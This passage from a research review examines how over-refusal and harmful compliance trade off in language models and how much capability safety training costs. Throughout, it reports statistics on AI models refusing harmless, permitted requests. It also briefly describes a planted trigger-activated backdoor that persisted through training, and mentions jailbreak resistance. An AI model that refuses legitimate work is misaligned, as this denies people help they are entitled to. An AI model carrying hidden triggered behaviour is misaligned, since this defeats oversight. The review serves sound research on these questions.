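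Cui and colleagues automated the writing of test prompts. Mixtral, an open model with few safety restrictions, produced 2,000 harmful requests in each of ten categories, such as privacy, violence and deception. It then rewrote each one as five requests that sound dangerous but have a safe answer. For example, a question about breaking into a house became one from somebody who had lost their own keys. Three other models voted on whether each rewritten prompt was harmless, and about 80,000 passed. The benchmark also has about 600 harmful prompts and a hard set of about 1,000 harmless prompts that at least three leading models had refused.

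The hard set greatly exaggerates how often people would run into a refusal. Llama 3 8B refused 69.3% of it but only 6.8% of the full set. Some of those refusals may also be right, because some of the prompts may be harmful. When Cui and colleagues checked the voting models against expert labels, the models had labeled 16% of the harmful prompts as harmless. Few of the original rewrites were harmful, so they estimate that under 2% of the full set is. The share is probably higher in the hard set, because it consists of prompts that drew refusals and models are more likely to refuse harmful prompts.

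### The 2024 correlation

Cui and colleagues found that models that refused more harmful prompts also tended to refuse more of the hard harmless ones. The rank correlation was 0.89, where 1 means the two rankings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated. Claude 3 Opus refused 98.1% of the harmful prompts and 91.0% of the hard harmless ones. The 2024 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo refused 12.7% of the hard harmless prompts, down from 57.4% for the 2023 version, but it answered 37.9% of the harmful prompts, up from 5.3%. GPT-4 Turbo was an exception because it also refused 12.7% of the hard harmless prompts but answered only 3.5% of the harmful ones.

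Cui and colleagues also list refusal rates on the full set for 20 of the models, and those give a rank correlation of about 0.88. So the correlation on the hard set doesn't seem to be due to some of the tested models having helped to select that set.

The definition of safety is a bigger problem. Cui and colleagues counted a model as safe when it refused a harmful prompt, so they were correlating two refusal rates. A model that is quick to refuse anything will score high on both. A model that corrects the premise of a hateful question instead of refusing may do no harm, but could still count as less safe. The 0.89 correlation shows that models from 2023 and 2024 which refused more harmful prompts also refused more harmless ones, which isn't quite the same as a link between over-refusal and harm.

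### The 2026 audit

Al Hasan and Biswas tested open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, on XSTest, OR-Bench and two collections about social groups. ToxiGen contains hateful and harmless statements about 13 groups, and BOLD contains harmless prompts based on Wikipedia. A judge model labelled each response as a refusal, a safe answer or an unsafe answer. Harmful compliance is the share of harmful prompts that get an unsafe answer, so a safe answer to a harmful prompt does not count against the model.

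With these measures, a trade-off would appear as a strong negative correlation, because models that refuse more would help less with harm. The correlation was −0.032 (p = 0.89). The rates on OR-Bench show why:

| Model | Harmful compliance | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.16% | 0.80% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.30% | 11.12% |
| Airavata-7B | 11.70% | 40.70% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 29.71% | 0.26% |

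The four models showed no consistent trade-off between safety and answering harmless requests. Llama and DeepSeek differed in the way a trade-off would predict, but Qwen did well on both measures, and Airavata, an Indian model, did badly on both. Given Qwen's results, a developer comparing only these four would have no reason to accept Llama's refusals for the sake of safety.

Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that the two failures are effectively independent, but 21 models are too few to establish this. The 95% confidence interval around their correlation runs from about −0.46 to 0.41, so a moderate trade-off is still possible. The result also depends heavily on Airavata, whose over-refusal rate is nearly four times the next highest. Without Airavata, the correlation on OR-Bench calculated from their results table (which lists 22 models) is about −0.38. A rank correlation, which limits the influence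 of extreme values, is about −0.31 with Airavata included. Chance could easily produce either figure with so few models. Both are negative, as a trade-off would imply, but much weaker than the 2024 result.

### How much depends on the judge

The main judge was Llama 3.3 70B, and Qwen2.5 32B labelled the same responses as a check. The correlation between the two judges' rates was 0.990 for over-refusal but only 0.356 for harmful compliance. On ToxiGen, for example, both judges put Llama-3.1-8B's over-refusal rate at just under 9%, but one put its harmful compliance at 0.11% and the other at 1.12%. Most disagreements involved answers with partial disclaimers or indirect help, where it is unclear how much help counts as harmful.

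Errors in one measure weaken its correlation with any other. If both judges are equally unreliable and make independent errors, an agreement of 0.356 between them would shrink a true correlation of −0.5 to about −0.3. This effect alone can't reduce a strong negative correlation to −0.032, but it makes the audit weaker evidence that there is no trade-off.

The human check doesn't settle which judge to trust. One of the researchers reviewed 50 XSTest responses on which the judges supposedly disagreed, and agreed with the Llama judge on 47 and the Qwen judge on 41. If the judges disagreed on all 50, those counts can't both be right, because they add up to more than 50. The paper's appendix also reports perfect agreement between the judges on XSTest.

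A model's refusal rate also depends on which harmless prompts are used. Airavata refused 40.70% of those in OR-Bench but only 1.56% of those in XSTest. The XSTest rates seem too low, because each matches a whole number of refusals divided by all 450 prompts in the test, of which only 250 are harmless. Dividing by 250 would raise Llama-3-8B's rate from 4.22% to 7.6%, but Airavata's only to 2.8%, so Airavata's extreme over-refusal is specific to certain kinds of prompt.

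### Why the two studies disagree

A few models appear in both studies, and comparing their results gives some idea of how much the scoring matters. Cui and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B answered 5.0% of OR-Bench's harmful prompts, while Al Hasan and Biswas found that it gave unsafe answers to 0.30%. For Qwen 1.5 7B, the figures are 15.0% and 4.30%. Some of the gap may come from the change of judge, but we would expect such a gap if many answers to harmful prompts are safe.

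The choice of models probably matters too. Cui and colleagues tested mostly well-known assistants, including Claude, GPT and Gemini models. Their developers had all put considerable work into safety, and the models differed mainly in how strict they were. Al Hasan and Biswas left out proprietary models and included several small regional ones. A developer with little safety data can easily produce a model that refuses the wrong requests and answers the wrong ones, and a few such models will hide a trade-off among the rest. Newer models such as Qwen2.5 also do well on both measures, which suggests that developers have got better at training models to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. Neither study shows how much each of these differences contributes.

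### A larger comparison with newer models

*aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) compared 121 proprietary and open models, and its result lies between the other two. Safer models tended to refuse more harmless prompts. The paper's over-refusal score, which averages four tests including XSTest and OR-Bench, is higher for models that refuse fewer of these prompts. Its correlation was −0.22 (95% interval −0.40 to −0.02) with a score for handling harmful content safely, and −0.39 (−0.54 to −0.20) with resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training. The paper calls this a "safety tax", a term that usually refers to a loss of general capability rather than over-refusal.

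This is evidence of a real but weak relationship. A correlation of −0.39 accounts for about 15% of the variation between models, and −0.22 for about 5%. The stronger link with jailbreaks makes sense, because a plainly harmful request is easy to tell from a harmless one, whereas many jailbreaks hide a harmful request inside a story or another innocent-looking task. A model that refuses requests framed this way more often will also refuse some people who really are writing a story.

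The scores, where 100 is best, include several well-known proprietary models:

| Model | Avoiding over-refusal | Handling harmful content | Resisting jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-3.5 | 67.2 | 99.3 | 70.5 |
| Claude-4.5 | 82.3 | 97.0 | 98.5 |
| GPT-4o | 94.4 | 97.5 | 51.4 |
| GPT-5 | 87.9 | 95.6 | 90.2 |
| Grok 3 | 94.4 | 94.0 | 47.4 |
| Grok 4 | 88.3 | 97.0 | 73.2 |
| Gemini 3 | 94.4 | 93.2 | 70.3 |

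GPT-5 and Grok 4 resist jailbreaks much better than their predecessors but refuse more harmless prompts. Claude-4.5 improved on Claude-3.5 in both respects, though it scored about two points lower on ordinary harmful content. So a new generation can resist jailbreaks better without refusing more harmless prompts, although Claude-3.5 refused so many that it had more room to improve.

Deniz and colleagues ran each prompt once, in English, with randomness turned off for nearly all tests. They left the companies' content filters on, so some refusals may come from a separate filter instead of the model's training. The averages can also hide frequent refusals in particular subjects. *RefusalBench* found that Claude Opus 4.7, a later model than those in the table, often refused harmless biology prompts. This would matter a great deal to a biologist, but it is weak evidence of how the model handles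 everyday questions.

### Model size or post-training?

Bai and colleagues found in 2022 that larger models handled the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness better. Among released models, the effect of size is less consistent. In OR-Bench, Llama 3.1 70B refused far fewer hard harmless prompts than the 8B version (3.0% compared with 31.0%), but it answered more harmful prompts (30% compared with 9%). Qwen 1.5 72B refused more of the hard harmless prompts than the 7B version (46.9% compared with 39.2%) and answered fewer harmful ones (5.6% compared with 15.0%).

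Deniz and colleagues report that a model's overall score rises quickly up to about 4 billion parameters and slowly after that. Qwen3.5 gained over 14 points between 0.8B and 4B, but only about 3 more between 4B and 27B. They conclude that above about 4 billion parameters, post-training (everything a developer does after pretraining) matters more than size. But the overall score averages nine areas, including factual accuracy and secure programming, so it doesn't show where safety or over-refusal stops improving.

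Two models in the audit give more direct evidence. DeepSeek made its R1-32B model by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B on reasoning written by the much larger R1, so it has the same size and pretraining as Alibaba's assistant version of Qwen2.5-32B. On OR-Bench, Alibaba's version refused 0.17% of the harmless prompts and gave unsafe answers to none of the harmful ones. DeepSeek's version refused 0.13% of the harmless prompts and gave unsafe answers to 15.69% of the harmful ones. Post-training therefore made a large difference to safety while over-refusal hardly changed. A single pair can't show how often this happens, but comparing these two models is much fairer than comparing a Llama model with a Qwen model.

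Al Hasan and Biswas also found that models resemble others in their own family more than those in other families, which they attribute to each company's post-training. The pattern is plausible, but they compared only a few generations of Llama and Qwen, and the differences between the two families weren't statistically significant (p = 0.07 for over-refusal and 0.14 for harmful compliance).

In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, Canale (2026) examined how much training models of different sizes need to reach the same safety target, and registered the analysis plans before seeing the results. If the training effort grows as N^α, where N is the number of parameters, an α below 1 means that larger models need less effort per parameter.

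The first study reanalysed public data on text classifiers with 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters, which other researchers had trained to withstand automated attacks. The target was to cut the attacks' success rate to 10% without losing more than two points of ordinary accuracy. The computing needed grew as N^0.60, where N is the number of parameters, so a model ten times larger needed about four times as much. When the classifiers trained against a weaker type of attack, none reached the target at any size, so reaching it depended on the training method rather than on size. The smaller classifiers went through more rounds of training, which may have inflated the computing they used and made scaling look better than it was.

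In the second study, Canale trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The exponent was −0.05 for correcting false answers and 0.48 for correcting stated dispositions such as seeking power. The exponent for sycophancy (agreeing with whatever view the user has expressed) was too uncertain to classify. Canale also planted a hidden behaviour set off by a trigger phrase. Training removed it quickly if the training data included the trigger, but otherwise it persisted at four of the five sizes tested.

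These results suggest that some corrections can require relatively fewer resources in larger models, but they don't show that larger models have a smaller trade-off between safety and helpfulness. Neither study measured over-refusal, and the second study's main tests used two-choice questions, which don't allow refusals. Canale's full protocol does limit over-refusal, because otherwise a model could reach a safety target by refusing everything.

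### What a scatter of models can't show

Released models differ in their pretraining data, size, post-training and refusal rules, and often in the filters around them. The Pareto frontier that matters to a developer is the set of best trade-offs between safety and helpfulness among the models it could train. A scatter plot of other companies' models can look quite different from this frontier.

Suppose a developer with good safety data can release either a model with 7% over-refusal and 1% harmful compliance, or a more permissive one with 1% over-refusal and 7% harmful compliance. A second developer, with worse data, can choose between 13% over-refusal with 7% harmful compliance, and 7% over-refusal with 13% harmful compliance. The correlation between the two rates across the four models is zero, yet each developer must accept one more point of harmful compliance for every point of over-refusal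 it removes. The reverse can also happen. If every company could train a model that did well on both measures, but some preferred to refuse broadly and others to refuse little, their models would show a strong trade-off that none of them had to make.

Qwen2.5-32B's rates on OR-Bench show that a model can refuse nearly all of the benchmark's harmful prompts while answering nearly all of its harmless ones, at least according to the Llama judge. A developer whose model refuses 10% of the same harmless prompts therefore can't blame an unavoidable conflict between safety and helpfulness, although it may lack the data or computing power to do as well. But the harmful prompts are direct requests, so the result doesn't show that Qwen2.5-32B could resist determined jailbreaks without refusing more harmless prompts.

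Comparing one model under different instructions is closer to the choice a single developer faces, because the weights stay the same. When Röttger and colleagues gave the small Mistral model a safety-focused system prompt, full compliance with harmful prompts fell from 64% to 3.5%, while full and partial refusals of harmless ones rose from 1.6% to 18.8%. Cui and colleagues told four models to be both helpful and safe, and all four refused more prompts of both kinds. GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusal rate rose by about 35 percentage points on harmful prompts and 55 on hard harmless ones. Mistral Large had a much better trade-off, with increases of about 20 points on harmful prompts and 10 on harmless ones.

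This is good evidence of a trade-off for someone who can change only the system prompt. It is weaker evidence about training, because changing the prompt mostly makes a finished model more or less cautious, whereas training can teach it to distinguish requests it used to confuse.

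## Controlled training experiments: how much capability safety training costs

Controlled experiments come closer than comparisons of released models to isolating how much capability safety training removes. Researchers run the same tests on a model before and after training it on safety data. Many recent experiments use reasoning models, which write out a long series of intermediate steps before they answer. Safety training could greatly reduce these models' capability, because anything that cuts the steps short can make the answer wrong.

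### The "safety tax" on a reasoning model

In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned all the weights of s1.1-32B on 1,000 safety examples, making five passes through the set. Other researchers had made s1.1-32B, a reasoning model, by training Qwen-32B-Instruct on worked solutions.

Huang and colleagues did this separately with two datasets. In DirectRefusal, which they built, the reasoning before every refusal is the same sentence: "I should not answer this question!" The second is SafeChain, a much larger dataset from which they used 1,000 harmful prompts. Its reasoning is long and depends on the request. In one example, the model is asked for classified details of FBI investigations. It reasons for several paragraphs about why someone might ask and what harm an answer could do, then declines.

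They measured general capability with competition mathematics (AIME 2024), graduate-level science questions (GPQA) and a broader set of mathematics problems (MATH500). For safety, they sent each model 1,000 harmful prompts, and a moderation model judged the answers. All figures are percentages:

| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-32B-Instruct | 16.67 | 40.40 | 65.20 | 40.76 | 16.70 |
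| s1.1-32B | 40.00 | 58.59 | 91.60 | 63.40 | 60.40 |
| s1.1-32B + DirectRefusal | 13.33 | 35.35 | 48.80 | 32.49 | 0.80 |
| s1.1-32B + SafeChain | 30.00 | 51.52 | 87.40 | 56.31 | 30.80 |

DirectRefusal nearly eliminated harmful answers but cut average accuracy almost in half. The model then scored lower on these tests than Qwen-32B-Instruct, which never received the reasoning training. SafeChain halved the harmful answers and lowered average accuracy by about 7 points.

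The second row shows the reverse effect, in which reasoning training made the model less safe. It had raised the share of harmful answers from 16.7% to 60.4%, so the later safety training was partly undoing that increase. Both results look like the forgetting that Lin and colleagues described.

The model got 214 fewer MATH500 problems right after DirectRefusal training, a loss far too large to be chance. The loss from SafeChain is less certain, at 21 problems on MATH500, 14 on GPQA and 3 on AIME.

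The harm measure is also stricter than it sounds. In an example from Huang and colleagues, a user asked what the f-word is in Spanish. The original model worked out a vulgar verb, and the moderation model marked the answer as harmful. The DirectRefusal model declined to answer, while the SafeChain model tried but wrongly concluded that no such word exists. Many people would call this question harmless, so some of the apparent gain in safety may be over-refusal.

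### Why SafeChain's creators found no loss

*SafeChain* (2025), which introduced the dataset, concluded that training on it preserves reasoning. Huang and colleagues say that their results contradict this, but the two papers used different models. The original tests were on DeepSeek-R1-1.5B and 7B, small models that DeepSeek had trained on the reasoning of its much larger R1. Huang and colleagues repeated their experiment on a larger model of this kind and on LIMO-32B, another reasoning model based on Qwen, this time measuring capability with GPQA alone:

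| Model | Safety data | GPQA | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 32B | None | 55.56 | 50.70 |
| | DirectRefusal | 40.40 | 6.30 |
| | SafeChain | 54.55 | 42.10 |
| LIMO-32B | None | 49.49 | 29.50 |
| | DirectRefusal | 34.85 | 1.20 |
| | SafeChain | 41.41 | 30.50 |

With SafeChain, the DeepSeek model answered only two fewer of the 198 questions correctly. This fits the original claim, so the disagreement is mostly about whether the claim extends to other models. It doesn't seem to extend to LIMO, which lost 8 points and became no safer.

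The small loss in the DeepSeek model came with only a small safety gain, as harmful answers fell from 50.7% to 42.1%. In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) also found a small gain in the 7B DeepSeek model, where SafeChain raised an average of several safety scores from 44.0% to 49.6%. SafeChain may therefore preserve reasoning in these models partly because it changes them very little.

### Does unfamiliar training data cause the loss?

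Huang and colleagues offered another explanation for the DeepSeek result. A DeepSeek model generated SafeChain's reasoning, so the text resembles what the smaller DeepSeek models already produce, and training on it may disrupt them less.

Xie, Huang and colleagues tested this idea directly in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026). They first asked the model to rewrite the reasoning and the refusal in each safety example in its own words. If the model didn't finish a rewrite or commented on the instructions, they used the original text. They then trained the model on the resulting examples.

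They tried this with DirectRefusal and two other datasets of about 1,000 examples. STAR-1 contains careful reasoning about written safety policies. The examples in R1-ACT all follow the same three steps of understanding the request, judging whether it is harmful and working out a response. The starting model, s1.1-7B, averaged 57.8% in reasoning accuracy and gave safe answers to 38.3% of harmful prompts.

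| Safety data | Reasoning, original text | Reasoning, rewritten text | Safety, original text | Safety, rewritten text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5 | 48.7 | 99.5 | 96.3 |
| STAR-1 | 40.7 | 44.1 | 98.4 | 98.1 |
| R1-ACT | 21.1 | 42.3 | 98.4 | 98.4 |

Rewriting recovered about three quarters of the loss from DirectRefusal, over half of that from R1-ACT and a fifth of that from STAR-1. In the 32B version of the model, DirectRefusal reduced reasoning accuracy from 68.4% to 47.0%, and rewriting brought it back to 60.1%. The safety rate against jailbreaks was lower with the rewritten text (82.0%) than with the original (91.6%).

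These effects are large for a change of wording, and another experiment supports them. Xie and colleagues trained on 600 examples and varied the share that the model had rewritten. Accuracy rose from 29.0% with none rewritten to 66.4% with all rewritten.

They also report that models whose answers to mathematics problems changed more had lost more accuracy. This is weaker evidence, because a model that has stopped solving mathematics problems will write different answers.

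It is less clear that familiarity explains the benefit. Rewriting DirectRefusal also replaces a single repeated sentence with varied reasoning, so the benefit could come from the variety. Researchers could test this by having a different model rewrite the same examples. If familiarity is the cause, those rewrites should help much less.

As in the ALTSTEER experiments, some of the lost accuracy may be due to over-refusal. Xie and colleagues attribute the changed mathematics answers to stock safety phrases the models picked up in training. The DirectRefusal model often refused harmless requests, avoiding over-refusal on only 49.8% of XSTest's harmless prompts, compared with 100% before training.

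Refusals can't easily explain the R1-ACT result, though. That model avoided over-refusal on 81.2% of the harmless prompts, but its MATH500 score still fell from 81.4% to 20.0%. It may have used the short, fixed reasoning format on problems that need a longer solution. The tests also cut answers off at 5,000 tokens (words or word fragments), so some wrong answers may be unfinished.

Accuracy also fell with more data, from 56.6% to 16.4% as Xie and colleagues increased the number of original DirectRefusal examples from 100 to 600. Yet ten examples were enough to raise safety from 38.3% to 89.3%, and ten from STAR-1 raised it to 98.2%. They conclude that the model could already recognize harmful requests and needed only a little training to respond to them safely. If so, most of the examples in a set of a thousand near-identical refusals add little safety and greatly reduce accuracy.

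However, a smaller dataset doesn't prevent over-refusal. When trained on ten examples from R1-ACT, all of them harmful requests, the model avoided over-refusal on 43.8% of the XSTest prompts, about half the figure for the full dataset. The full dataset also includes harmless requests that the model considers and then answers, which teaches it when not to refuse.

On the rewritten data, training a low-rank correction instead of all the weights did even better, with 98.7% safety and no loss of reasoning. But Xie and colleagues' comparison run has exactly the same three main safety scores as the untrained model, so it can't be used to tell how much of this was due to rewriting.

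### Training on the model's own answers

All of these experiments used supervised fine-tuning. In reinforcement learning, the model trains on its own answers, so the text is never unfamiliar. If unfamiliar text alone caused the loss in capability, reinforcement learning should cause a much smaller loss.

Sun and colleagues' results suggest that this isn't enough. They trained the 7B DeepSeek model with two common reinforcement learning methods, PPO and GRPO, rewarding it only for safe responses. General capability, averaged over five tests of mathematics, coding and knowledge, fell from 65.5% to 62.1% with PPO and 61.8% with GRPO. Fine-tuning on STAR-1 lowered it about as much, to 61.5%.

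This model lost only 4 points after training on STAR-1, whereas s1.1-7B lost 17 in Xie and colleagues' experiment. The models, tests and training settings all differed, so the reason for the gap is unclear, but the loss from training on a given safety dataset isn't fixed.

Sun and colleagues' own method, SAVeR², begins with a short round of fine-tuning on 100 safety examples. In the reinforcement learning that follows, GPT-4o grades each response to a harmful prompt on four things:

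- whether the reasoning recognises the danger in the request
- whether the reasoning and the answer are free of harmful content
- whether the reasoning and the answer agree
- whether the answer offers useful advice as well as declining

The training also includes mathematics, coding and general questions, with rewards for correct answers, as well as harmless requests that look risky. When the safety gradient conflicts with the reasoning gradient, the method projects out the conflicting part.

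With this method, the 7B model's average safety score rose from 44.03% to 92.80%, while its general capability score fell from 65.50% to 64.82%. Capability rose slightly in the 1.5B and 14B models. The team also trained the full 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1. Its share of safe final answers rose from 94.6% to 98.8%, and its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 86.6% to 85.3%.

Sun and colleagues say this effectively eliminates the safety tax. That is roughly true of the averages, but the 7B model solved 56 of 166 competitive programming problems, down from 66 before training. Small gains elsewhere offset this drop in its average.

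They also removed parts of the method one at a time. With the full method, the 7B model scored 93.1% on MATH500 and 33.7% on the programming problems. These scores fell to 90.6% and 30.1% without the mathematics, coding and general questions, and to 90.6% and 32.5% without the projection. Both parts seem to help, but by a few points at most, and the tests are small enough that chance could explain some of the difference.

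Over-refusal was harder to prevent than lost capability. Before training, the 7B model refused an average of 4.7% of the harmless prompts in three tests. SAVeR² raised this to 47.7% without the harmless training requests and to 22.3% with them, which is still almost five times the original rate. The model's mathematics and coding scores stayed nearly the same, so capability tests alone would not have shown this increase in refusals.

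### Is there a ceiling on helpful refusals?

Safety training can also make a model refuse without offering any other help. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion*, tested how helpful a fine-tuned Llama 3 model could be on prompts from a safety dataset. Another model scored its answers for helpfulness from 1 to 5. More than 30% got the lowest score, and generating 64 answers per prompt instead of 16 didn't improve the scores.

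If those scores cover every answer, this is unsurprising, because generating more answers shouldn't change the proportion that are good, though it makes at least one good answer more likely. The researchers also ran a better test, in which they trained the model on the best answers from each batch. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers, making the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one, without a separate reward model. The preferred answer was the highest-scoring safe one, and the rejected answer was usually the lowest-scoring unsafe one.

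They measured harmlessness on openly harmful requests and helpfulness on ordinary instructions, where a judge compared the model's answers with a reference:

| Training | Harmless answers | Helpfulness win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 46.73 | 50.00 |
| Safety pairs only | 90.38 | 35.90 |
| Helpfulness pairs only | 30.00 | 68.32 |
| Both together, 16 answers per prompt | 99.52 | 54.41 |
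| Both together, 64 answers per prompt | 99.42 | 54.33 |

Training on both kinds of pairs made the model safer and more helpful than it was at the start, but left it 14 points short of the helpfulness it could reach without safety training. Choosing from four times as many answers didn't close the gap. Training on the two objectives one after the other was worse, with helpfulness win rates between 34% and 46%.

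Huang, Lin and colleagues attribute the trade-off between safety and helpfulness to the prompts used in safety training. A bare request for something dangerous leaves little room for a helpful answer, so a model trained on many such requests learns that being safe means being unhelpful. Their method, MORA, finds safety prompts that draw unhelpful answers and uses a language model to combine each one with a legitimate request. For example, a question about stealing cars might become one about how thieves get into cars and how an owner can stop them. The model being trained then writes several answers to each new prompt. MORA keeps the prompts that draw both safe and unsafe answers, selects those with the biggest gap between the best safe answer and the worst unsafe one, and uses these two answers as the training pair.

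The researchers replaced the ordinary safety prompts with 5,856 combined ones. In a comparison that used a different helpfulness dataset, the resulting model was harmless 96.5% of the time and had a helpfulness win rate of 79.1%. The method with the next-best combined score reached 94.0% and 70.1%. In another experiment, they kept the original safety data and added up to 5,000 combined prompts. Helpfulness rose steadily to about 73%, while harmlessness stayed above 97%.

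This is good evidence that the prompts in the training data affect the trade-off. It is weaker evidence about over-refusal, because the tests used openly harmful requests and ordinary instructions, with little in between. A model could do well on both and still refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process.

The prompts also can't be the whole explanation. OpenAI's researchers made answers to malicious prompts much more helpful by changing what they rewarded.

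### Rewarding the most useful safe answer

OpenAI's safe-completion training rewards the model with a safety score multiplied by a helpfulness score, instead of rewarding correct refusals. Yuan and colleagues also ran their matched comparison on 620 prompts related to biological risks. The new method made safe answers about half a point more helpful on the four-point scale, at the same level of safety.

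Before the reinforcement learning, the model also learns from examples to answer harmless requests in full, give general guidance when the details would be dangerous, and otherwise decline with a reason and an alternative. OpenAI also changed its rules on illicit behaviour, which are now based on whether the answer would make wrongdoing materially easier instead of whether the user seemed to be asking for advice on it. Some of the extra helpfulness may therefore come from more permissive rules instead of the reward. But the human reviewers, who never saw either set of rules, rated the new model slightly safer, so the gain in helpfulness doesn't seem to have made the model less safe.

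The comparison between GPT-5 Thinking and o3 is more realistic but less controlled, because the two models also differ in architecture, training data and general ability. In automated grading, GPT-5 Thinking was safer by 9 percentage points on ambiguous prompts and 10 on malicious ones. Human reviewers rated it safe in 90% of cases and o3 safe in 85%. They found GPT-5 Thinking more helpful in 56% of comparisons and o3 in 32%.

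GPT-5's unsafe answers were also less dangerous than o3's. Of its unsafe answers to the biological prompts, 14.7% had moderate or high potential for harm, compared with 42.7% for o3. Counting unsafe answers alone would not show this improvement.

These experiments measured helpfulness on safety-related prompts and didn't test mathematics or coding, so they provide little evidence about the loss that Huang, Hu and colleagues measured. The reward can also lead training to favour unsafe answers to borderline requests. Suppose a safe alternative scores 1 for safety and 0.6 for helpfulness, for a reward of 0.6. A full answer that breaks the rules slightly might score 0.7 for safety and 1 for helpfulness, for a higher reward of 0.7.

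### What still fails on ambiguous requests

*OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well current models handle such requests. Each of its 115 sets of prompts covers a single task and includes a harmless version, a malicious version, an ambiguous version that could come from a well-meaning or malicious user, and four rewordings of the ambiguous version. Because the task stays the same within a set, a change in the model's behaviour should mostly reflect the apparent intent.

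They scored 20 models on helpfulness from 0 to 1, counting every unsafe answer as 0. GPT-5.4 did best with an average of 0.56, and the average for all the models was 0.42. An average of 1 isn't realistic, because a malicious request leaves little room for safe help. On the ambiguous prompts alone, GPT-5.4 scored 0.63 and the average for all the models was 0.48.

The low scores came mostly from unsafe answers, which scored zero, rather than from caution. When a model answered both the harmless and the ambiguous version of a task safely, its helpfulness was only 0.04 lower on the ambiguous one. On these prompts, a model could often become safer and more helpful at the same time.

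Models gave a general answer to the original question in 22% of cases, and 58% of those answers were unsafe, compared with 52% of direct answers. A general answer can leave out the instructions and still reveal which weakness to exploit. The safest common approach was to turn the request into a safer task and help with that in detail, for example by explaining how to recover your own account instead of how people break into accounts. Only 19% of these answers were unsafe. However, models may choose general answers for the most dangerous prompts, so the difference doesn't prove that reframing would have led to safe answers to the same prompts.

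This is awkward for safe-completion training, because general guidance is one of the three kinds of response it teaches. Uppaal and colleagues also showed models the prompts they had answered unsafely and asked what kind of response would be appropriate. GPT-5.4 often classified the request as needing a limited answer or a refusal, even though it had given unsafe details the first time.

Small changes in wording also affected safety. Models answered all five versions of an ambiguous prompt safely in 53% of cases and all five unsafely in 21%. In the remaining 25%, they answered some versions safely and others unsafely.

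The exact rates are uncertain because Claude Sonnet 4.6 did the grading. On ambiguous prompts, its severity scores differed from the human average by 0.78 on a scale from 0 to 3, compared with 0.56 for a typical human annotator. It seems to have mostly rated answers as less severe than people did, so the true rates of unsafe answers may be higher.

### How much of the cost is avoidable?

Some helpfulness is lost because the goals themselves conflict. A model can't both give somebody working instructions for a poison and withhold them. The goals also conflict when a researcher and a criminal send exactly the same words, because the model has to give both the same kind of answer. Better training can produce a more useful answer that is still safe, but it can't teach the model to tell the two people apart.

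Safety training doesn't inherently require a model to get worse at algebra, since declining to help a poisoner and solving an equation are responses to different prompts. The largest losses came from training on safety data alone, often with a fixed phrase or format. Rewriting the text recovered more than half of the loss from two of the three datasets that Xie and colleagues tried. SAVeR², which also trained on mathematics, coding and general questions, lowered the 7B model's scores by less than a point on average. A loss of a point or two may be harder to avoid, but the tests are too small to measure it reliably.

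Over-refusal falls between the two. Including harmless examples in the training data greatly reduces it, which means much of it is avoidable. But no method here made a model very safe without increasing its over-refusal.

*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) used DPO to train models that carry out tasks with software tools, where safety means not taking harmful actions. Across all the training configurations, safety and helpfulness fell along a straight line, with safer models being less helpful (R² = 0.77, meaning that the line accounts for 77% of the variation). Training on both objectives at once produced another point on the line, even though the training data contained strategies that were both safe and helpful. A consistent trade-off across many training runs therefore doesn't show that the goals conflict, because better behaviour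 was possible and the training failed to produce it.

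## Experiments with methods that treat the whole model alike

Training only part of a network is worthwhile if it beats good methods for training all of it. Plain refusal training is too weak a comparison, because better data alone can recover much of the capability a model loses in such training. Four recent methods are harder to beat. NSPO and OGPSA remove the part of each safety update that would disturb other abilities. RACO balances safety and helpfulness at every step. With preference vectors, a developer trains separate models and then adds up their weight changes.

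### Changing only what general tasks don't use

A weight matrix multiplies the list of numbers that reaches it. Some changes to the matrix make no difference to a given input, because the change multiplied by that input comes to zero. Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, looked for changes that have no effect on general tasks but can still alter the response to a harmful prompt. Their method, NSPO, works like this:

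1. Run 1,000 examples of common-sense questions, mathematics and code through the starting model. For a weight matrix W, store the inputs it receives as the columns of a matrix X.
2. Compute XXᵀ and its eigenvectors, a set of perpendicular directions. Each direction's eigenvalue shows how much the general examples use it.
3. Keep the directions with eigenvalues below 0.0005 and make them the columns of a matrix U.
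4. During safety training, multiply each gradient of W by UUᵀ, which removes everything outside those directions.

If the remaining eigenvalues are exactly zero, the total change Δ satisfies ΔX = 0, so

(W + Δ)X = WX

and the general examples get the same outputs as before.

Suppose W has a single row, (1, 1), and the general examples produce the inputs (1, 2) and (2, 4). Then XXᵀ has rows (5, 10) and (10, 20), with eigenvalues 25 and 0. The direction with eigenvalue 0 is (2, −1), which the general examples never use. If the safety gradient is (5, 0), its projection onto that direction is (4, −2). With a learning rate of 0.1, the outputs are:

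| Input | Original weights (1, 1) | Ordinary step (0.5, 1) | Projected step (0.6, 1.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General, (1, 2) | 3 | 2.5 | 3 |
| Harmful, (2, 1) | 3 | 2 | 2.4 |

The projected step changes the output for the harmful prompt a little less, but leaves the general output alone.

Unlike PCGrad's first-order protection, the equation above holds for steps of any size. The protection also extends through the network, because if one layer's outputs stay the same, so do the next layer's inputs. In practice it is approximate, because eigenvalues are rarely exactly zero, which lets small changes through, and because text unlike the 1,000 examples may use directions that those examples didn't.

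### NSPO's results

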